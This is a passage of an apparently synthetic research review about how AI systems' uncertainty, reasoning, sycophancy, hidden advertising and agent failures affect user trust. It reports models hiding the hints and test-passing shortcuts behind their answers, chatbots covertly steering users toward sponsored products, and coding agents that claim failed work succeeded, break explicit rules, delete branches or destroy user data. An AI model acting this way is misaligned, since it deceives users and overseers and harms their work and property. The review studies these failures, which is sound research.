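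A later experiment suggests that hedging doesn't always reduce trust. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance. Each of the six groups had only about 26 people, and results from a party game may not apply to medical questions. Still, users may take an occasional "it could be" as a sign of honesty or good judgement, and constant doubt as a sign of incompetence.

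Training may have made models less likely to express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the human preference ratings developers use in training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. A model that learns from such ratings will tend to sound confident, whatever its internal probabilities are.

### Plans and written reasoning

An agent's plan may be a useful form of transparency because users can read it before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much users were involved at each stage. The approach worked well when the plan was good and users took part in the execution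 where necessary. But users easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible.

A plan can also be correct but incomplete. "Pay the outstanding balance" looks fine to anyone who reads it, but the agent may still choose the wrong account when it gets to that step.

A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its answer, so a user can read all of it without learning the real cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option (A). This biased the models towards (A) on new questions, including ones where it was wrong. The models wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

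Models built to reason at length before answering can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates depend on the kind of hint.

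Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which the company mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. The company cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

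Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. These percentages come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

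Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving, because it mentioned fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took shortcuts on 20 of every 100 tasks throughout training (an invented figure). It would have mentioned about 18 of them at the start and about 13 by the end, so the number left out would have risen from about 2 to 7. Among tasks where it mentioned no shortcut, the share that involved one would have risen from about 3% to 8%.

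Visible reasoning is still useful. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, and a user who reads "I'll just make the test pass" has learned of an important one. But an admission is much stronger evidence of a problem than reasoning without one is evidence that there is no problem. Users who treat the two as equally informative will put too much trust in answers whose reasoning looks clean.

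Some of a model's reasoning may never appear as text. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking typical of reasoning models. If models do more of their work this way, the displayed text will cover less of it.

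### Disclosing that AI was involved

A widely reported finding seems to show that openness reduces trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments on trust in people, including professors and analysts, who disclosed that they had used AI in their work. Others trusted these people less than those who disclosed nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to AI use seeming a less legitimate way to do the job. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

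This finding is about trust in the person who used the AI. A student who learns that her professor graded her essay with a chatbot may think the professor is lazy even if she believes the grade is accurate. She also doesn't learn from the disclosure how the chatbot reached the grade or how often it gets grades wrong. The finding is therefore poor evidence about what happens when an AI system is open about its own behaviour.

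Telling people that they are dealing with an AI has had mixed effects. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment at a truck-sharing platform in which a voice chatbot got 11% fewer responses from drivers when it began its calls by disclosing that it was an AI. Vocal fillers such as "um" reduced the effect, although they don't indicate how well the chatbot works. In another experiment, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned where it came from. But knowing that an AI had written advice encouraging dishonesty made little difference to how often people followed it. Irlenbusch points out that people can learn from a label who or what produced an output, but not whether they should rely on it.

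### When transparency informs

Explanations help more when checking them is easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. A path drawn through a difficult maze is quick to check, because the user only has to see whether it crosses a wall. Many explanations are harder to check. If an assistant justifies a tax answer by citing a rule the user doesn't know, she has to look up the rule before she can judge the explanation.

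The information also has to concern the specific answer. A permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help users decide which ones to trust. An overall accuracy figure is more useful because users can judge from it how much checking to do, but not which answers to check. The hedges in the worked example saved time because they appeared mostly on answers that were wrong.

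People have less reason to examine an answer once they have accepted it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people stop and think, for instance by having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chose a design by asking users which one they trusted could easily pick one that does less to reduce overreliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends similar steps, such as requiring users to consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

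People also need information to check the advice against. Irlenbusch reviews a study of loan decisions in which evaluators improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to question it with.

The assistant would help the traveller with the missed connection more by showing her the policy's clause on connections than by assuring her that it has carefully reviewed the policy, because she can't use that assurance. It could also note that it isn't sure whether two separately booked flights count as one journey, so that she could ask the insurer before paying for another flight.

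## Experiments on perceived intent

An insurer's assistant that reads policies perfectly could use that skill to help a traveller claim for a missed connection, or to talk her out of claiming. In the second case, a more able assistant would do her more harm, so users have good reason to judge intent separately from ability. They judge intent by cues such as whether the assistant flatters them, takes sides, leaves things out, promotes products or does things they didn't ask for.

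*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) gives examples of such inferences from seven people who tried a product-advice chatbot. One liked that it "didn't try telling me what a wonderful choice I made". Another saw no sign of an "agenda or narrative". Two thought a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive products. But a neutral manner is weak evidence of good intent, because a chatbot that hid a commercial aim well would also seem neutral.

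### Measuring intent separately

Mao and colleagues, whose Reddit experiment also tested brief rationales, asked participants to rate the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence separately. The benevolence questions included whether it "has my best interests in mind". On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. Participants were more willing to believe that the assistant could analyse a post than that it had their interests in mind.

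Participants saw an assistant with either one function or three. Seeing three functions made people think the assistant could do more, but it did not reliably raise their ratings of its intelligence or any of the three kinds of trust.

Participants who found the assistant more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, even after Mao and colleagues accounted for how intelligent it seemed. The standardised coefficient was 0.335 for benevolence, compared with 0.071 for integrity and 0.015 for ability, neither of which was reliable. A personable manner might therefore make an assistant seem to care about its users without making it seem more competent or honest. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not vary how humanlike the assistant was. People who already thought it was benevolent may have been more inclined to rate it as humanlike.

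Benevolence may also matter less than competence and integrity. A University of Basel press release on the news service idw describes a study in which those two qualities mattered most to whether people saw a chatbot as reliable. Benevolence was less important as long as the chatbot had both. Participants attributed these qualities to the AI itself, not only to the company behind it.

### When agreement looks insincere

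Sycophancy combines praising users with adopting their opinions. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested these behaviours separately. They had 224 people in the US discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued for that opinion or kept giving both sides. In both cases, it used warm praise with some participants and a neutral tone with others.

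Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere". The table shows average authenticity scores out of 7, with higher scores meaning the chatbot seemed more sincere.

| | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised the user, and more authentic when it did not. In the group that got both praise and agreement, 26 people wrote sceptical comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another participant talked to a neutral-toned chatbot that was instructed to take his side whatever he said. He did not think it was programmed to agree with him, and explained, "I think I was making good points".

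The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. The contrast between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the standard errors, neither row's difference would be significant alone. Participants also rated the praising versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 against 4.81. The evidence about trust is indirect, because Sun and Wang estimated the effect on trust from the statistical link between authenticity and trust. Praise also increased the sense of human contact, which went with higher trust, so flattery may raise trust in one way while lowering it in another.

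The neutral chatbot that changed sides is more worrying for calibration. About 73% of its users kept their original attitude or moved further in the same direction, compared with 57% of those whose neutral chatbot gave both sides. The analysis was exploratory, and average attitudes did not change significantly, but it suggests that the least noticeable form of sycophancy may also entrench people's opinions the most.

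### When the chatbot disagrees

A University of Michigan study found that when a chatbot disagrees with people, they can come to view it less favourably without changing their minds. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports that Atakan Atamer and colleagues gave 482 US adults one of three imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants chose what to do, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning.

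People became more confident when the AI supported them, but not significantly less confident when it challenged their reasoning. Those it challenged were more likely to see it as "machine-like" and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that an AI that seems less human may also seem less benevolent, though the Michigan release doesn't report a direct measure of intent.

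People in both the Michigan study and Sun and Wang's tended to react badly when a chatbot did not support them, although Sun and Wang also found that agreement can look insincere. In their experiment, a chatbot that kept giving both sides produced more irritation and fault-finding (2.75) than one that adopted the user's opinion (2.09). Agreement seems to arouse suspicion mainly when something, such as lavish praise, suggests that the chatbot would have agreed with anything. The Michigan participants saw only one response, so they could not tell whether the AI would also have supported the opposite choice.

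A user who suspects sycophancy should learn more from disagreement than from agreement. As an invented example, suppose she is 50% sure her decision is right. A frank assistant would agree with 80% of right decisions and 20% of wrong ones, while a sycophantic one would agree with 95% of both. If she thinks her assistant is equally likely to be frank or sycophantic, agreement should raise her confidence to 60%, and disagreement should lower it to 23%.

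The Michigan participants did the reverse. They became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but their confidence did not change when it disagreed. Their dilemmas had no right answer, so it was defensible to keep their opinions after one objection. By the same reasoning, though, the AI's agreement was not a good reason to become more confident.

How a chatbot disagrees seems to matter too. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 US adults on political disagreement. When the chatbot listened actively, people were more willing to talk again with an AI or a person who held opposing opinions. An assistant may therefore be able to challenge users without seeming to be against them.

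An AI's support can also affect how people handle real conflicts. In an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported by the public radio station WRVO (2026), people who talked to an affirming AI became 25% more convinced that they were right than people who talked to a non-affirming one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour.

### Selling and leaving things out

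A chatbot that promotes products may serve an advertiser at the user's expense. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a February 2026 OpenAI notice about testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an early experiment, reported in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that showed no advertisements, included unlabelled advertisements in its answers, or included labelled ones.

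People found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. This drop in trust was justified, because the label revealed a commercial aim that the unlabelled version also had. Even with labels, 49% of participants did not notice any advertisements. Some of those who noticed them asked the chatbot about the advertising instead of clicking on the disclosure.

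Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested stronger promotion on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. They then learned which books were sponsored and chose again between the book and the money.

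| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose one | Correctly identified promotion | Change in share keeping their book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first on a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Shown first by a chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

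Participants named the books they thought had been promoted, and the third column gives the average share of those books that were sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero. Only 22.3% of those with an openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, fewer people chose a sponsored book, but fewer also noticed the promotion. Labels and an advance warning did not significantly reduce the number who chose sponsored books.

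Much of the persuasion seems to have come from how the chatbots described the *other* books. Adding caveats about these books, or describing them flatly and briefly, was more strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book than praising the sponsored books was. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so this is only a correlation. Withholding information may be hard to detect, because a user can notice exaggerated praise but can't easily notice that the chatbot has left out a good reason to buy another book.

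Learning about the promotion afterwards made some people value their choice less. Between 30% and 39% of participants in each group had initially kept their book, so a 5-point drop is about one in seven of them. The change on the search page was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built through conversation may be especially fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. They infer this from a change in what participants did with their book, and did not directly measure whether participants trusted the chatbot less.

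Users can have good reason to suspect a commercial assistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which gentle nudges in the operator's instructions led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. In the paper's own experiments, the strongest of four prompts that a user could add cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Wary users may therefore do better to change how they ask than to try to spot promotion in the answer.

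### Telling users about a chatbot's motives

Experiments that predate current chatbots showed that a description can change the motives people attribute to a chatbot. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot was either caring, without motives or manipulative. The manipulative chatbot was described as trying to make them buy its service, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). In every group, half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

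MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the people told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. Only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed it. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

The conversations then reinforced these beliefs. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively, while the opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. A user's first impression of a chatbot's intent can therefore influence its replies, which then seem to confirm that impression.

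Less specific descriptions of AI may have little effect on trust. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, had 280 Italians read a text about AI's history, AI's technical abilities or how to make tiramisu, then imagine using AI in several situations. Neither AI text raised trust significantly above that of the tiramisu group, but neither described a particular system's intentions towards them.

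Showing people a chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect in a recent experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw no disclosure, some saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method of persuasion and an order to conceal its aim.

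Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the instructions disclosed. The label added little information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Compared with the label alone, disclosing the instructions made people rate the conversation as 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and the chatbot as about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

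Those judgements matched the chatbot's actual purpose, but the smaller change in opinion was not necessarily an improvement. The chatbot had been told to persuade with facts and evidence, and people who know that a speaker wants to persuade them may discount sound arguments along with weak ones.

A warning can also lower trust without making users less susceptible to a chatbot's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, compared with no banner. It did not reliably change whether people thought they were in the right or intended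 to make amends, though the confidence intervals do not rule out a small effect.

The warning was accurate, so people were right to trust the chatbot less, but its advice still influenced them about as much as it did without the warning. One reason may be that they still felt just as understood and cared for. The warning was also general, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure identified the exact position the chatbot would defend. Salvi and colleagues' labels identified the sponsored books but not the slanted descriptions of competing books. Users may resist influence better when they know what to look for in the conversation, but these experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

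Revealing a chatbot's manipulative tactics can also affect trust in AI more generally. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that does this. Among people who used it, belief that AI has users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18, while it barely changed in the comparison group (4.60 to 4.54). If users apply what they learn about one manipulative chatbot to all AI systems, they may trust honest ones too little.

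### Looking for problems and finding few

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the US to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose overall, whether or not they found problems. Participants who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

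A user who looks for a problem in a chatbot and finds none should trust it more, but only a little if her search would probably have missed the problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has a hidden bias, and her questions would reveal such a bias only one time in five. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to 44%.

The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* explains that participants often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could easily miss implicit bias or social manipulation. A professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations also reassured them. Some of the increase in trust may have come simply from spending time with a helpful chatbot, since there was no comparison group that used it for something other than probing.

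### Long use, real stakes and the company behind the model

Most of these experiments captured first impressions. Sun and Wang's participants, for example, chatted for an average of 5.8 minutes. Over months, a user might notice that an assistant has never disagreed with her, or that its recommendations keep favouring the same shop. She might also become attached to it and stop checking its advice. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use could strengthen persuasion or make people more sceptical, but their experiment covered only a single shopping session, so it can't show which.

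The stakes were also low. A poorly chosen e-book costs a few dollars, and the Michigan dilemmas were imaginary. Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants discussed real conflicts, but the researchers measured what they said they would do about them. People might look harder for a hidden motive before following advice on a medical treatment or a pension. The experiments also did not test an agent that takes unrequested actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The closest case was unrequested advertisements, which are much easier to ignore.

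Laboratory chatbots usually have no real company behind them, so participants have no reputation, prices or past conduct to draw on. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), people who tried an AI interviewer did consider the organisation's choice to use one. One said an AI interview made it seem that "the company didn't have time to sit down". Others thought AI suited interviews that had to follow a script.

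*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) compares chatbots to salespeople working towards goals set by the organisation that deploys them. Customers can judge a salesperson's manner in a few minutes, but they also need to know who pays the commission. Users who accused Anthropic of sabotage over Claude Fable 5 were judging the company's decisions as well as the model's answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closest to testing this, because it measured attitudes to the campaign as well as to its chatbot. But participants knew the campaign only from one conversation, whereas a company's customers may have years of experience with it.

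## Records of real use: sessions, online posts and incident reports

Online posts, session logs and bug reports come from people who use AI systems for months, often on work that matters to them. Most experiments lack such long use and real stakes. But these people were not randomly assigned to an erratic or a steady system, so a link between bad behaviour and lost trust may have some other cause. The records also miss silent users, such as those who gave up on a chatbot without complaining or never noticed that its answer was wrong.

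### What people post about trust

Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, analysed 197,618 posts from 39 Reddit forums, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid online workers first labelled 2,987 of the posts as expressing trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. Five workers labelled each post, and the majority label counted. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers discarded the posts with the most inconsistent labels, which left 2,583. They tested several language models on 517 of these and used the best one, GPT-4.1-mini, to label the whole collection.

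The model classified 29% of posts as expressing trust, 28% as expressing distrust, 7% as expressing both and 36% as expressing neither. The shares for trust and distrust are close partly because they combine groups with different views. Posts that seemed to come from software developers, academics or business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while posts from ordinary AI users, the largest group, expressed more distrust than trust.

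The tie is also less exact than it looks. In the tests, the model found 92% of the distrustful posts but only 77% of the trusting ones, and it was more likely to apply the distrust label wrongly than the trust label. If it made errors at the same rates throughout, the true figures would be about 32% trust and 25% distrust. But among the posts that people had labelled, 41% showed distrust and 35% showed trust. Both attitudes are clearly common, but the study can't establish which is more common.

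Distrust outweighed trust in the posts just after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Trust rose in mid-2023 after the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 2, then distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference that November. By the first half of 2025, trust was slightly ahead. Pessianzadeh and colleagues link these shifts to major releases, but their charts mark nine launches and events in 31 months, so almost any shift would fall close to one of them. Releases also draw in newcomers and critics, which changes who is posting.

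A second model sorted the posts by the qualities they mentioned. Based on the published counts, 91% of posts expressing trust mentioned the system's competence, 72% familiarity with it and 48% its reliability. Among posts expressing distrust, 68% mentioned unreliability, 60% incompetence and 41% opaqueness. People therefore mention reliability more often when explaining distrust than when explaining trust, perhaps because they take it for granted until it fails.

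These categories only roughly match this report's topics of opaque and inconsistent behaviour. "Unreliability" covered inaccurate answers as well as inconsistent ones, so it would include a chatbot that was wrong every time. "Opaqueness" mainly meant secrecy about data. Moral qualities such as integrity came up less often, but the models were poor at detecting them, and the human labellers had also struggled to identify them.

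The writer's own experience of using AI was the most common reason for both trust and distrust. Writers mentioned the companies responsible more often in distrustful posts than in trusting ones.

### How often people complain about inconsistency

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, looked only at problems. They used a language model to extract about 32,000 complaints about seven chatbots from Reddit posts and comments over almost the same period, and to sort them using a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Of these complaints, 58% concerned validity and reliability, a category that covers most kinds of poor performance.

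Inconsistent, unreliable or unpredictable output accounted for 12.1% of all complaints. That figure includes 2.6 percentage points for inefficient performance, so fewer than one in ten complaints were about inconsistency itself. Factual errors and fabrications accounted for 11.0%, and complaints that a model had got worse over time accounted for 2.2%.

Inconsistency can be common or important even if it accounts for a small share of complaints. Users have to ask twice to discover it, and may then report it as a different problem. The traveller whose assistant first said yes and then no might complain only that it gave her wrong information about her insurance.

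Chatbot users on Reddit seem to mind not knowing what a company is doing far more than not knowing how its model reasons. Only 1.2% of complaints were about explainability, meaning how a model had reached an answer or what the answer meant. Transparency and accountability accounted for 16.4%, including complaints about unclear prices, usage limits, moderation rules and model versions. One user guessed that the average person wants a summary rather than the full chain of thought.

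Some users responded to unreliable answers by checking facts themselves or comparing several chatbots. They still used AI heavily but relied less on any single answer.

### What goes wrong in coding sessions

Session logs are more informative than posts because they contain the user's request, the agent's response and what the user wrote next. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that software developers had made public. They looked for breakdowns that the developer had objected to or corrected. A language model flagged 29,896 possible cases, and a second check kept the 16,118 that quotations from the log supported. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

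The table gives the share of breakdowns that took each form, for agents in code editors and for command-line agents. Some breakdowns took more than one form.

| Form | Example | Editor | Command line | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 32.3% | 49.5% | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Added endless scrolling when asked for pages | 28.4% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
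| Misreported its own work | Claimed that failed tests or uploads had succeeded | 20.4% | 26.7% | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 22.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | Blamed a cache for faults in the code | 12.8% | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Did more than asked | Changed a presentation when asked a question about it | 11.5% | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | Used syntax that the system didn't accept | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% |

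Misreporting matters most for calibrating trust because it hides the other failures. One developer asked an agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried to use the feature, they got an error because the database lacked a required column.

Breakdowns became rarer per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting what they had done. Both problems could still have become less frequent per message, so agents did not necessarily become less honest about their work.

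Tang and colleagues label 90.5% of the breakdowns as a loss of only "effort or trust", but they did not measure trust. The label means the developer spent time on misleading output but the project was not damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse.

The logs show how a problem ended in only 1,504 cases. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. These figures may understate how often agents catch their own errors, because the study counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected to it or corrected it. An error that an agent found and fixed first would usually not appear. The study also missed errors that developers fixed themselves without mentioning them, so faulty code was probably more common than the logs suggest.

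Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. After a session with a breakdown, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because some projects are harder than others, but a developer who watches an agent more closely after a bad session is still responding to real evidence that another breakdown is more likely.

### Limits that users could not see

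Developers often let an agent act alone because they believe certain actions are off limits to it. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public bug reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to reconstruct 30 episodes in which such beliefs were wrong.

In three of the episodes, the user understood a control correctly, but the control failed. One developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from running dangerous commands, including deleting branches (separate lines of work in a project). The tool listed all 14 rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice.

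Opacity was a much more common cause. In 17 episodes the control worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In five others, the user relied on a written instruction, which a model might not follow, as if software enforced it. In the last five, the user did not know that the agent or tool could do such a thing.

A hidden control can also make an agent look erratic. Some people gave Codex's desktop app full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it still refused to delete files they had explicitly authorised it to delete. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", and the behaviour varied from one conversation to the next. One of them took the app's code apart and found that a saved setting, separate from the visible one, determined the outcome. Few users could have discovered this, so most could only guess why the agent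 had refused.

In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after it had done damage, and in none did they notice before the agent acted. This is partly because Yan included only episodes involving an action or change with real consequences, so a problem that a user spotted and prevented would rarely have qualified. Yan also chose well-documented cases and was the only person to code them, so the counts are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

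### Two incidents step by step

In one of Yan's cases, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, a feature described in the product's documentation. The user inferred that the rules would apply whenever the agent worked on files there. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, and the agent was editing files through typed commands. One of these edits put an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed the problem days later, when Git, which tracks versions of a project, stopped treating the file as text. The user restored the file from a backup, but the backup contained the same corruption.

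The user had based their trust on the documentation, which was reasonable. Weeks of smooth work would not have revealed the mistake, because as long as the agent did nothing that broke the rules, its behaviour would have looked the same whether or not they had loaded.

In one of Tang and colleagues' cases, a developer wanted to let people log in to an app without a password. The agent changed the settings of the service that held the app's user accounts, and the developer found that this had replaced the account store and destroyed existing data. The developer later learned from an error message that the agent's next changes would delete the store again. The developer swore at the agent, undid its code and had to repair the damage by hand, then told it to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

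Despite the angry message, this developer still trusted the agent enough to want its advice, but withdrew its permission to act. Yan's reports describe a similar pattern. People who said what they had changed afterwards relied less on the agent to follow a rule and more on safeguards they could inspect, such as a program that checks every edit before it happens.

### When an agent does more on its own

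Incident databases cover a wider range of products. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. Five arise while the agent is working: users don't know its role, where its information came from or what it is doing, they can't control it, or it oversteps its task. Four concern errors that go unnoticed, happen too fast to stop, continue after someone tries to stop them or can't be repaired. The other three develop over time, as the agent's behaviour drifts, its permissions spread to new purposes or its users come to depend on it.

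All 12 kinds occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked mostly alone, but the two settings differed in how much people could see and undo. A chatbot user can see a bad answer on the screen, whereas a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

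Only 38 of the incidents involved users being unable to tell what an agent was doing. This is probably an undercount, because incident databases record harm more consistently than they record what the user could see at the time.

Users can take an AI system's error as a sign of the company's intentions. For example, an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, answered customers under the name "Sam" and blamed a login fault on a rule limiting each customer to one device. No such rule existed. Customers took the answer as an official statement, complained publicly and, according to reports, cancelled subscriptions. They could still fairly blame Cursor for letting an unchecked system speak in its name.

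### How experienced users supervise agents

Usage data show what people do, whether or not they complain. In early 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asked for approval before each action. According to The Decoder, new users switched to automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the study, puts the figure at over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that the rate of user interruptions rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

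These two trends are compatible, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while one who no longer does so has to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore be replacing constant checks with occasional intervention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, as users with calibrated trust should. Establishing that their trust was calibrated would also require evidence that they interrupted the right actions.

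*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier, suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may simply have been adjusting the default setting to suit their preferences. Wary users may also have left. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has come to trust the agent more.

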